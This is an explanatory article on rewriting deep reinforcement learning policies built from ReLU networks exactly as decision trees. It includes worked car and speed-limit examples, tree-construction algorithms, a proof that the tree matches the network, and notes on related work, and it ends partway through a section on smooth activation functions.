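# Can deep reinforcement learning policies be rewritten exactly as decision partitions?

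## What is a deep reinforcement learning policy, and what would an exact rewrite of it be?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the function that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this function. The network is hard to interpret because it often has thousands of weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

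Many of these networks, though, use only piecewise linear units. Such a network divides the space of possible observations into flat-sided regions and applies one linear rule inside each. In principle, someone could write down the regions and their rules as a list or a decision tree and replace the network with it, without changing the agent's behavior at all. That list or tree is an exact rewrite of the policy.

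### A car that must stop at a station

Cohan (2021), in *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained networks on a task small enough to draw on paper. Picture it as a car on a straight track. The car stands at position 0, the station is at position 100, and the car should get there and stay. The observation consists of two numbers, position $x$ and velocity $v$. The action is the acceleration $a$, negative for braking. At each step the reward is

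$$1 - (0.01\,|x - 100| + 0.001\,|a| + 0.01\,m),$$

where $m$ is 1 if the car is at its maximum speed of 100, and 0 otherwise. A car idling at the start earns 0 per step and a car parked at the station earns 1. No term rewards stopping as such. Stopping pays because a moving car leaves the station again.

Position and velocity describe the car's environment completely, so the observation is the same as the state. In harder tasks, the agent gets only partial information, such as a camera image from the cab. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the word "observation" only for that case. A policy can also be stochastic, giving a probability for each action, but the car's policy will be deterministic, giving one acceleration for each observation.

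### Three ways to divide the input space

A feed-forward network passes the observation through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer takes weighted sums only. Write $s$ for the observation, $W_k$ and $b_k$ for the weights and constants of layer $k$, and $\sigma$ for the ReLU. A policy with $L$ hidden layers is then

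$$\pi(s) = W_{L+1}\,\sigma\big(W_L\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1 s + b_1)\cdots) + b_L\big) + b_{L+1}.$$

Three hidden units are enough for a toy version of the car's policy. With weights chosen by hand:

$$a = 0.1\,\sigma(100 - x - 5v) - 0.2\,\sigma(x + 5v - 100) - 0.5\,\sigma(v - 20).$$

The first unit is on when the car is slow for the remaining distance, and its term speeds the car up. The second is on when the car is too fast for that distance, and its term brakes. The third adds braking above speed 20.

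An activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off for a given input. At position 20 and speed 10 the pattern is on, off, off, and the formula shrinks to $0.1(100 - x - 5v)$, an acceleration of 3. The same shrinking happens at every input with that pattern, because a unit that is off contributes nothing and a unit that is on passes its weighted sum through unchanged. The set of all inputs that share a pattern is an activation region. The car's policy has four of them with any area:

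| Where the car is | Units on | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| $x + 5v < 100$, $v \le 20$ | first | $10 - 0.1x - 0.5v$ |
| $x + 5v > 100$, $v \le 20$ | second | $20 - 0.2x - v$ |
| $x + 5v < 100$, $v > 20$ | first, third | $20 - 0.1x - v$ |
| $x + 5v > 100$, $v > 20$ | second, third | $30 - 0.2x - 1.5v$ |

(Exactly on the line $x + 5v = 100$ the first two units are both off. That makes two more patterns, whose regions are infinitely thin.)

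A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant, even if some units switch on or off within it. In the table, the four activation regions have different rules, so each is also a linear region. If we change the weight 0.5 to zero, the third unit still switches on at speed 20, so there are still four activation regions. But the switch no longer affects the acceleration, so those four regions merge into two linear regions.

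Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that much of the literature ignores the difference between activation regions and linear regions. They prove that activation regions are always convex, while linear regions need not be. They also show that for generic weights the two counts are very similar, with exceptions such as when all the units in a layer are off, so that many activation patterns lead to the same output. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Their example is a network with six hidden units that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. It has seven activation regions, five of which have nonzero area, but only three linear regions. One of those three is not convex, so a partition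 into convex pieces needs at least four. The length of a rewrite therefore depends on how its pieces are defined. Cohan treats every linear region as having its own activation pattern, so the counts in that work are counts of activation regions.

Some policies choose from a few actions instead of setting a number. An action region is the set of inputs for which such a policy picks the same action. Suppose the car can only accelerate or brake, and accelerates when the formula above is positive. It then brakes throughout the second and fourth rows of the table and in part of the third. At position −100, the car accelerates at speeds between 20 and 30 and brakes between 30 and 40, though the activation pattern is the same throughout. So an action region can include several linear regions, and its border can run through one.

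### Trees, exact rewrites and distillation

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, such as whether the position is below 60 or the speed is below 8. An oblique decision tree tests a weighted sum of the inputs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) defines it as a binary tree in which each node tests whether $P \cdot X + v \le 0$, where $X$ is the input and each node has its own weights $P$ and constant $v$ (this $v$ is not the car's velocity). Each leaf holds either an action label or a linear formula.

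For the car, an oblique tree needs two tests, whether $100 - x - 5v \le 0$ and whether $v - 20 \le 0$, and its four leaves hold the four formulas from the table. An ordinary tree cannot reproduce the policy exactly because it tests one input at a time and the border $x + 5v = 100$ runs diagonally across the plane. It can only approximate that border with a staircase, which gets closer as steps are added but never matches it.

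A decision partition divides the whole input space into regions, each with a simple rule, and can be stored as a tree or a list. It is an exact rewrite of a network if, in exact arithmetic, it gives the same output as the network for every input. Orfanos and Lelis prove that their algorithm, which builds an oblique tree node by node from the network's weights, produces an exact rewrite of any fully connected ReLU network with one output. The proof doesn't show that the policy performs its task well, so if the policy fails to stop at a station, the tree will too.

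Distillation builds a tree from a network's behavior instead of its weights. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the common method, in which a trained network, the teacher, generates a large set of state-action pairs and the researchers derive a tree from them. Methods such as VIPER belong to the same family. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) describes such imitation as copying the network "approximately", and the approximation is only as good as the samples. Suppose every sampled run of the car stays below speed 20. A distilled tree could match the policy on all of them but omit the third unit's effect, and then brake far too gently when the car rolls downhill at 25. The exact tree includes that case because it is derived from the weights, which determine the network's output for every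 input.

An exact rewrite covers every state, so it includes leaves for states the agent never reaches. In one of Cohan's small policies, with two layers of four units, the network divided the plotted window into 14 regions, and the car's path touched 9 of them.

The terms used in this field don't reliably show whether a paper's conversion is exact. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes transforming a network into a tree, but the tree is derived from samples. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use "exact distillation" for conversions that preserve equivalence. A claim about every input is what identifies an exact result. The field usually divides readable policies, as Saulières does, into those that are understandable by design and surrogate models that learn to imitate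 an opaque policy. An exact rewrite fits neither category because it is made after training, like a surrogate, but expresses the same function in another notation instead of learning to imitate it.

### An older relative in control engineering

Engineers were designing controllers region by region long before anyone trained a policy network. In gain scheduling, they split a nonlinear control problem into linear sub-problems, design a linear controller for each, and combine the controllers, often by blending them smoothly. Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, date much of the classical theory to the 1960s and list uses from aerospace to process control. Explicit model predictive control is even closer to a ReLU policy. Ordinary model predictive control solves an optimization problem at every time step to choose the next action. Bemporad (2000), in *Explicit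 solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, showed that for linear systems with constraints the resulting control law is continuous and piecewise linear, so an engineer can work out all the regions in advance and the controller only has to look up a formula. However, Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the planning horizon, the input dimension and the number of constraints. Conversely, *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that a ReLU network of known size can represent such a law exactly.

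An engineer who derives an explicit controller starts by writing down the objective, and each region of the controller corresponds to a set of constraints that bind there. In a trained network, each region instead corresponds to a pattern of units being on or off, and nobody has assigned those units a meaning.

### What people want from the rewrite

Some people want to read the policy. Orfanos and Lelis are among the researchers who write policies as short programs, on the grounds that people understand programs more easily than networks. An oblique tree is a program made of if-then-else statements and linear formulas.

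Others want to prove things about the policy, such as that the car never passes the station at speed, and this doesn't require anyone to read the tree. Chang and colleagues keep the network for driving and run the verification software on the equivalent tree. This made verification up to 21 times faster on MountainCar, a standard test problem where a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, and up to twice as fast on CartPole, another standard problem where a cart balances a pole.

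The most ambitious hope is to find out what the agent pursues. A goal-relevant feature is a property of the observation, or of the network's internal state, on which the agent's pursuit of its goal depends. Suppose the car has two more inputs, the outside temperature and the position of the station, which now changes from run to run. Training may leave a small weight on temperature through some accident of the data, so that temperature affects the action. Temperature is still not goal-relevant, because the car stops at the station even if someone freezes the thermometer reading. Velocity is goal-relevant, because a car with a frozen speedometer cannot stop where it should, but it only provides information about how to reach the goal. Only the station's position represents the goal itself, since changing that reading makes the car stop somewhere else.

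We can't distinguish these cases from the linear rules alone. In the first row of the table, the coefficient on velocity is five times the coefficient on position. That shows how strongly each input affects the acceleration, but not what the car is for, and the ratio would change if someone measured speed in other units. In the original task, the station appears only in the constants, so a search through the inputs would not find the goal. Explainability researchers usually use "feature importance" to refer to the features of a state that affect the agent's decision, as Saulières reports of one earlier survey, so the term would also cover the thermometer.

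### Existence, computation and use

Even if a ReLU policy is a decision tree, we have to answer three separate questions before concluding that we can see what it is doing.

An exact rewrite provably exists for standard ReLU policies. Chang and colleagues extend this result to networks that pick the action with the highest score.

An exact rewrite can be hard to compute. The tree of Orfanos and Lelis has one level per unit, so 64 hidden units allow for $2^{64}$ paths, more than $10^{19}$. Many of these paths are contradictory, such as one on which the car's first two units are both on, so no input follows them. But an algorithm still has to identify the contradictory paths and store the rest.

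An exact rewrite may not help a person understand the policy. A tree with a hundred thousand leaves can be exact, fit on a laptop and speed up a verifier without making the agent's goal any clearer than the weights do. A reader may learn more from a distilled tree with ten leaves, even if it is wrong in places.

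## Why does a ReLU policy equal a decision tree, and how is the tree built?

As with the car's policy, a ReLU network reduces to one linear formula for all observations that share an activation pattern. The network is then a series of matrix multiplications, which can be combined into one. An exact rewrite therefore needs one matrix for each pattern and a way to identify an observation's pattern, which the tree's tests provide.

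### One pattern, one formula

Take an activation pattern and write $D_k$ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For every observation with this pattern, applying the ReLU in layer $k$ gives the same result as multiplying by $D_k$. If $x_k$ stands for the outputs of layer $k$, and $x_0$ is the observation $s$, then

$$x_k = D_k\,(W_k x_{k-1} + b_k).$$

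The product $D_k W_k$ is a masked copy of the layer's weights, with zeros in the rows of the units that are off. Substituting each layer into the next gives, for the whole region $r$ that has this pattern,

$$\pi(s) = W_r\, s + b_r,$$

$$W_r = W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1, \qquad b_r = b_{L+1} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots W_{k+1} D_k b_k.$$

The subscript $r$ labels a region, not a layer. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) gives an equivalent formula and credits it to a 2020 paper by Sudjianto and colleagues, who called the process "unwrapping".

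The same substitution explains why the regions have flat sides. Once we fix the states of all the units in earlier layers, a unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the observation plus a constant. Each unit therefore contributes one linear inequality, which requires this sum to be greater than zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. The region is the set of observations that satisfy all of these inequalities, so it is a convex polyhedron.

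A unit in the first layer has the same inequality for every input. For a unit in a later layer, the inequality depends on which earlier units are on, so its border bends wherever it crosses the border of an earlier unit. This is why the method uses a tree instead of a fixed checklist, so that the results for earlier units can determine which inequality to test for a later one.

An engineer can find the formula a policy applies to one observation without building a tree. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) point out that tracking which linear piece each layer uses for an input gives the network's effective weights at that input. They used this to examine individual hidden units of a trained network. The same method could recover the formula a driving policy used when the car braked. It is harder to find the formulas for all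 possible observations.

### A policy with three hidden units

The smallest networks with two hidden layers are enough to show the whole procedure. Let the observation be a vehicle's position $p$ and velocity $v$, and let the action $a$ be its acceleration:

$$h_1 = \sigma(p + v), \quad h_2 = \sigma(p - 1), \quad h_3 = \sigma(h_1 - 2h_2 - 1), \quad a = 0.5 - h_3.$$

The first two units form one layer and the third forms another. In matrix form,

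$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\; b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix},\; b_2 = -1,\; W_3 = -1,\; b_3 = 0.5.$$

It is hard to tell from these numbers how the vehicle will behave.

Suppose all three units are on. The masks then change nothing, and

$$W_r = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_r = 0.5 + 1 - 2 = -0.5,$$

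so $a = p - v - 0.5$. If instead the second unit is off, the mask removes the second row of $W_1$ and the second entry of $b_1$. The result is $W_r = (-1 \;\; {-1})$ and $b_r = 1.5$, so $a = 1.5 - p - v$. If the third unit is off, the mask $D_2$ is zero and everything before it vanishes, which leaves $a = 0.5$.

Three units allow eight patterns. To write the policy as a tree, we have to find out which of them occur.

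### Building the tree

The published algorithms differ in detail, but all start at the root with the whole input space and process the units in order, one layer at a time.

1. Write the next unit's weighted sum as a function of the observation. For a first-layer unit this is simply its row of weights and its constant. For a later unit, multiply its weights by the formulas already stored on this branch for the layer before.
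2. Split the node on whether this weighted sum is positive.
3. On the "on" branch, store the formula as the unit's output. On the "off" branch, store zero.
4. After the last unit, compute the network's output in the same way and write it in the leaf.

Step 3 applies the masking from the derivation to one unit at a time. Orfanos and Lelis set the unit's stored row to zeros before building the "off" branch. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, instead set the unit's outgoing weights to zero, which has the same effect.

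These steps alone produce a branch for every pattern, including patterns that no observation has, so the algorithm needs a feasibility check. The path from the root to a node is a list of linear inequalities, and a further split adds one more. The algorithm can check whether any observation satisfies them all by solving a linear program, which is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Fast solvers exist for these problems. One way to set up the check is to maximize the unit's weighted sum over the observations that reach the node. If the maximum is not positive, the unit is off throughout the node, and the algorithm drops the "on" branch. Minimizing the weighted sum shows in the same way whether the "off" branch is empty.

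Nguyen and colleagues generate all the rules first and then delete any rule whose conditions contradict one another. Chang and colleagues check for contradictions before they create each branch, so they never build anything beneath a branch that no input can reach. The order hardly matters for a handful of units, but for larger networks the number of branches that remain determines whether the tree can be built.

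In the example, the first test is whether $p + v > 0$. The second, on both branches, is whether $p > 1$. The third unit then has a different weighted sum on each of the four branches:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Weighted sum of the third unit | $h_3$ | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-1$ | off | $0.5$ |
| off | on | $1 - 2p$ | off | $0.5$ |
| on | off | $p + v - 1$ | off | $0.5$ |
| on | off | $p + v - 1$ | on | $1.5 - p - v$ |
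| on | on | $v - p + 1$ | off | $0.5$ |
| on | on | $v - p + 1$ | on | $p - v - 0.5$ |

The first row needs no check because $-1$ is never positive, but the second row does. On its path, $p + v \le 0$ and $p > 1$, and solving a linear program shows that $1 - 2p$ cannot exceed $-1$ under those conditions. So the third unit cannot be on while the first is off. This removes two of the eight patterns, and the finished tree has five tests and six leaves.

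The tree and the network give the same value of $a$ at two example points. At $p = 0$ and $v = 2$, the answers are yes to $p + v > 0$, no to $p > 1$ and yes to $p + v - 1 > 0$. This leads to the fourth row, where $a = 1.5 - 0 - 2 = -0.5$. In the network, $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = 1$, so $a$ is also $-0.5$. At $p = 3$ and $v = 3$, all three answers are yes, and the last row gives $a = 3 - 3 - 0.5 = -0.5$. In the network, $h_1 = 6$, $h_2 = 2$ and $h_3 = 6 - 4 - 1 = 1$, which also gives $a = -0.5$.

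### From six leaves to a speed limit

The six leaves hold only three different formulas. Four of them have the constant 0.5, and together they cover every observation on or below the V-shaped line $v = |p - 1|$. Above that line, the two remaining formulas are mirror images of each other around $p = 1$. The whole policy is therefore

$$a = 0.5 - \max(0,\; v - |p - 1|).$$

This is a speed limit of $|p - 1|$, which falls to zero at $p = 1$ and rises again beyond it. The vehicle accelerates at 0.5 at speeds up to the limit, and its acceleration drops by one unit for each unit of speed above the limit.

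Someone, not the algorithm, has to find this formula by noticing that four leaves agree and that the other two are symmetric. This is easy with six leaves and two inputs, but a person could miss the same symmetry among thousands of leaves with dozens of coefficients each.

The tree is also larger than necessary. The four constant leaves form one linear region that isn't convex, because $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ both lie exactly at the limit, while their midpoint, $(1, 1)$, is above it. Each leaf of an oblique tree covers a convex set, so any tree for this policy needs at least four leaves, two of them for the constant. Four are enough if the tree tests whether $p + v > 1$, then whether $v - p > -1$, and only then whether $p > 1$. The standard algorithm produces the larger tree because it branches on each hidden unit in turn, even when the result doesn't change the action.

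### Adding a choice between actions

When a policy chooses from a list of actions, the network computes one score for each action and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Inside an activation region every score is linear, but the highest score need not belong to the same action throughout, so the tree may need further splits. Chang and colleagues handle this with three rules, which they apply at each node:

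- If some hidden unit can still be either on or off, split on the earliest such unit.
- If no such unit remains but two actions can each have the highest score somewhere in the node, split on the difference between their scores.
- Otherwise, one action wins throughout, and the node becomes a leaf with that action as its label.

The paper's example is a network with two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, one hidden unit and three actions. The actions score $0.001$, $0$ and $\sigma(x_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. The first rule splits at $x_1 = 0$. Where the unit is off, the first action scores highest, so that node is a leaf. Where the unit is on, the first action scores highest up to $x_1 = 0.001$ and the third scores highest after that, so the second rule adds a split there. The tree has three leaves, two for the first action and one for the third. The second action has no leaf because it never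 scores highest.

Two actions have equal scores on the border between their regions, so Chang and colleagues require the tree and the network to break ties in the same way, for instance in favor of the action listed first. They call their trees "soft decision trees", a term that usually means the tests return probabilities, but their tests work like ordinary yes-or-no tests. Each one passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and checks whether the result exceeds one half, which happens exactly when the sum is positive.

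Orfanos and Lelis handle several actions more simply. They add tests below those for the hidden units to find the highest score. The first checks whether the second score is at least as high as the first score, the next checks whether the third is at least as high as the higher of those two, and so on.

Now suppose the vehicle in the example can only drive or brake, and brakes when $a$ is negative. The four constant leaves need no further split, since 0.5 is never negative. The other two each need one, at $p + v = 1.5$ and at $v - p = -0.5$. The tree now has eight leaves, although there are only two action regions, separated by the line

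$$v = |p - 1| + 0.5.$$

So the vehicle brakes only when it exceeds the speed limit by more than 0.5. This version of the policy brakes exactly when $p + v > 1.5$ and $v - p > -0.5$, which a tree with three leaves can express. Reducing the output from a number to a choice simplified the function but made the algorithm's tree bigger.

### Why the tree and the network always agree

Induction on the layers shows that once the branch leading to a node determines the state of every unit up to layer $k$, the stored formulas give the true outputs of layer $k$ for every observation that reaches that node.

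For the first layer, the tree's weighted sums are correct because they apply the network's own weights to the observation. If the observation takes the "on" branch, the ReLU passes the weighted sum through, and the tree stores exactly that formula. On the "off" branch, the ReLU outputs zero, which the tree stores.

Now assume the claim holds for layer $k$. The network computes the weighted sums of layer $k + 1$ by multiplying the outputs of layer $k$ by $W_{k+1}$ and adding $b_{k+1}$. The tree does the same with its stored formulas, which equal those outputs by assumption, so the weighted sums agree. The two cases of the ReLU then work as before. The formula at the leaf an observation reaches therefore equals the network's output.

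The two branches of a test are complementary, so each observation reaches exactly one leaf. Dropping an empty branch is harmless because no observation can reach it. For policies with discrete actions, Chang and colleagues add that if the scores and the tie-breaking rule are the same, the actions are too. They also prove that the algorithm never tests a unit before its formula exists. It always picks the earliest unsettled unit, so every unit that feeds into it already has a known state.

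Orfanos and Lelis follow one path through a network with three hidden units as an example. At the input $(0.5, -0.5)$, the first two units are off, so the algorithm replaces their rows with zeros, and the leaf's formula is $1.2x_1 - 0.12x_2 + 2.84$. Both this formula and the network give 3.5.

The argument holds for a network with random weights as much as for a trained policy.

### Who proved what

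The idea that a ReLU network is a tree has several sources, and they don't all prove the same thing. In 2014, Montúfar and colleagues studied how many linear regions a network can have. They tied each region to a pattern of active units, which gives an upper limit of $2^N$ regions for $N$ hidden units. A tree can be built from these patterns, but their aim was to compare deep networks with shallow ones.

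Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, already described the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks as widely known. They proved an equivalence between oblique trees and a special kind of model they call a locally constant network, which uses a ReLU network only to find the activation pattern and then looks up an output for that pattern in a table. To turn such a network into a tree, they rearrange it so that each layer has one unit, and each unit becomes one level of tests. In the other direction, a single hidden layer with one unit per test can reproduce a tree of depth $T$, which has at most $2^T - 1$ tests.

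Every ordinary ReLU policy can be written as an oblique tree with linear formulas in its leaves, but not every such tree can be written as a ReLU policy. A ReLU network's numerical output is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a border as a tree's output can. The formulas in neighboring leaves must therefore agree along their shared border. In the speed-limit example, both sloping formulas equal 0.5 at the limit.

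In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues converted ordinary ReLU networks to decision trees with an algorithm called EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree). They illustrate it with a network for the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The resulting tree has four paths, one of which has contradictory conditions. The paper's rule-extraction pseudocode assigns "greater than zero" to inactive units and "at most zero" to active ones, the reverse of the paper's own definition. Their tests include a control problem in which a sheepdog must collect and herd sheep.

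In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) made the broadest claim, that any network with any activation function has an equivalent tree. Aytekin acknowledges that for smooth activation functions this tree has infinitely many branches at a single unit, and that several earlier works overlap with the paper's results for ReLU networks.

Its first example shows what a tree can reveal when there is only one input. Aytekin trained a small network to compute $y = x^2$ for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. The network had four hidden units of a variant type called leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number (here 0.3) instead of setting them to zero. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many tests were redundant. After the answer yes to $x < -1.16$, for example, there is no point in asking whether $x < 0.32$. Removing such branches left five leaves:

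| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| $x < -1.16$ | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| $-1.16$ to $0.11$ | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| $0.11$ to $0.32$ | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| $0.32$ to $1$ | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| $x > 1$ | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

Aytekin concludes from the uneven borders that the network did not learn the symmetry of the square function. The outermost pieces also continue as straight lines forever, so the error grows as the input moves away from the training range. Near $x = 0.11$ the formulas give an output of about $-0.24$, although no square is negative. A reader can find these errors in the exact rewrite because five intervals are few enough to keep in mind and the reader already knows the correct function.

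Villani and McBurney stated the claim as a formal theorem in 2023. For every feed-forward ReLU network, some tree with linear inequalities on its edges and linear models in its leaves gives the same output for every input. They present this as a formal proof of Aytekin's observation. One step of the proof is loose, since it matches the tree's nodes one-to-one with the network's units. In general, a unit needs several nodes because its test differs from branch to branch. The three hidden units of the speed-limit policy, for example, need five nodes. The theorem still holds because the layer-by-layer induction proves it without that step.

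Villani and McBurney's theorem proves that a tree exists, but this doesn't support their claim that computing the tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". They note themselves that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

The versions made for policies also date from 2023. Chang and colleagues aimed at verification and concentrated on discrete actions and pruning. Orfanos and Lelis wanted short programs and used actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates future rewards to guide the actor's training. Only the actor has to become a tree, so they could keep it small while using a large critic, with two layers of 256 units in most of their experiments. When an action consists of several numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints, each leaf holds one linear formula for each number.

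### Exact forms that list no regions

The formula $a = 0.5 - \max(0, v - |p - 1|)$ is also an exact rewrite of that policy, without a list of regions. It is the easiest version to read, but other exact forms without regions are no easier to read than the network.

One of them is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end QP-based policies*, use the fact that a ReLU finds the nearest number that isn't negative. If its input is 3, the nearest such number is 3, and if its input is −2, the nearest is 0. A whole hidden layer therefore solves the problem

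$$z^\star = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z - (W_1 s + b_1)\rVert^2,$$

and a policy with one hidden layer is $W_2 z^\star + b_2$. In the speed-limit policy at $(0, 2)$, the weighted sums of the first layer are 2 and −1. The nearest point without negative coordinates is $(2, 0)$, which gives $h_1$ and $h_2$. The third unit would need a second program that takes the first one's solution as its input.

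Vega and colleagues trained a policy of this kind, using batches of 128 simulated runs, to move a cart so that it swings a hanging pole upright and balances it. From five starting points near the hanging position, both this policy and an ordinary ReLU policy swung the pole up and kept it there. This is expected, because the two forms can express exactly the same functions.

When a ReLU layer is written as an optimization problem, the objective doesn't describe the agent's goal. It only keeps the layer's output close to its weighted sums, so it has the same form for a policy that balances the pole and for one that lets it fall. The constraints don't describe the goal either. The ones that bind belong to units whose weighted sums are zero or negative, so they only restate the activation pattern. In model predictive control, by contrast, an engineer chooses an objective that describes the task.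 Vega and colleagues say that their framework preserves the transparency of model-based control. This is plausible for their lunar lander and quadrotor, where the quadratic program contains a model of the vehicle and penalties for its errors. The claim doesn't apply to a program that only restates a ReLU layer.

A stranger exact form is a game. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games*, prove that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a game between two players, Max and Min, who try to raise and lower the same payoff. Play starts at an output unit and moves backward through the layers:

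- At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop, which adds nothing more to the payoff, or continue.
- A player who continues collects the unit's constant, with its sign reversed if the player is Min. Chance then picks a unit in the previous layer, with probabilities proportional to the absolute sizes of the weights.
- If the chosen weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player.
- All later payoffs are multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights.
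- At the inputs, the game ends with a payoff equal to the input's value, again with its sign reversed if it is Min's turn.

Max's choice between stopping for zero and continuing for something better is the ReLU's choice between zero and its input.

The third unit of the speed-limit policy makes a short game. At $(3, 3)$, Max moves first. Continuing yields −1, the unit's constant, and multiplies what follows by 3, since the weights are 1 and −2. With probability 1/3 play moves to the first unit, where Max continues and can expect 6. With probability 2/3 it moves to the second unit, where the turn passes to Min, who continues and brings the payoff to −2. The total is

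$$-1 + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot(-2)\right) = 1,$$

which is $h_3$, so the acceleration is $-0.5$ as before. At $(0, 2)$, Min would do better to stop at the second unit, because continuing would give Max a payoff of 1.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos describe a linear region as a set of inputs for which the players' best strategies stay the same. In this example, those strategies specify which units are on and which are off, so a list of them would be as long as the list of activation regions. They also use the game to prove bounds on a network's output from bounds on its inputs, and they use the players' strategies as certificates that an input has a given property. But Max and Min have the same opposing aims in every ReLU network, so a reader can't learn anything about the vehicle's goal from them.

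## Which policies can be rewritten exactly, and where does exactness end?

The tree works because each ReLU multiplies its input $z$ by a gate of either 1 or 0, and a linear test decides which. Real agents also contain other parts, such as image filters, random sampling and memory. Any part that uses linear tests to choose among finitely many linear rules keeps the rewrite exact.

### Parts that keep the rewrite exact

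Like a ReLU, a leaky ReLU has two slopes, so it needs one test. On the "off" branch, Orfanos and Lelis multiply the stored formula by the smaller slope instead of replacing it with zero.

A convolution moves a small filter across an image and takes the same weighted sum at each position. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) write this as an ordinary layer. They flatten the image into a vector and build a matrix in which each row holds the filter's weights for one position and zeros elsewhere. The result is exact but has many units. An example network in *Policy Networks*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, starts with 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time. On an image of 84 × 84 pixels, each filter has 400 positions, so the first layer alone adds 12,800 tests.

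Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each patch of a layer's output. Finding it requires comparing pairs of numbers, and each comparison is a linear test. Monke and colleagues list all six comparisons for a patch of four, although three along each path are enough. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, need no tests, because the sum of two linear formulas is linear.

Many agents also rescale their observations by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If these numbers are frozen after training, the scaling is linear and can go into the first layer's weights. If the agent keeps updating them while it acts, the policy changes from step to step and the tree no longer matches it.

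### From the network's output to an action

A softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of $n$ actions into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A higher score means a higher probability, so the softmax doesn't affect the action regions if the policy takes the most probable action.

Continuous actions must stay within limits, such as the car's maximum acceleration. In Stable-Baselines3, policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization) clip any action outside the limits. Clipping is piecewise linear, so it adds at most two borders per action inside each region. Policies trained with SAC (soft actor-critic) instead pass the output through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The regions stay the same, but the rules in the leaves are no longer linear. For example, the rule in the first row of the car's table becomes $\tanh(10 - 0.1x - 0.5v)$. Orfanos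 and Lelis put the tanh in the leaves this way.

Many policies sample their actions from a probability distribution. The network computes the distribution's parameters, so the tree gives those parameters instead of an action. Suppose the car's scores are 0.1 for accelerating and 0 for braking. A tree that stores only the highest-scoring action gives "accelerate", but a car that samples its actions accelerates only 52% of the time. According to Stable-Baselines3's *PPO*, the library's prediction function samples unless the user asks for deterministic actions.

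A policy with continuous actions usually draws them from a normal distribution around a mean. In RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, the network by default computes both the mean and the size of the noise, so each leaf needs a second formula for every action. If the size of the noise is fixed, the action is the mean plus a constant times a random number. A tree that takes this random number as an extra input gives the action exactly.

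### Smooth hidden units and library defaults

The exact rewrite fails when the hidden layers use smooth activation functions. The slope of tanh changes at every point, so no single linear rule holds over any interval. GELU has the same problem because it multiplies its input by a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

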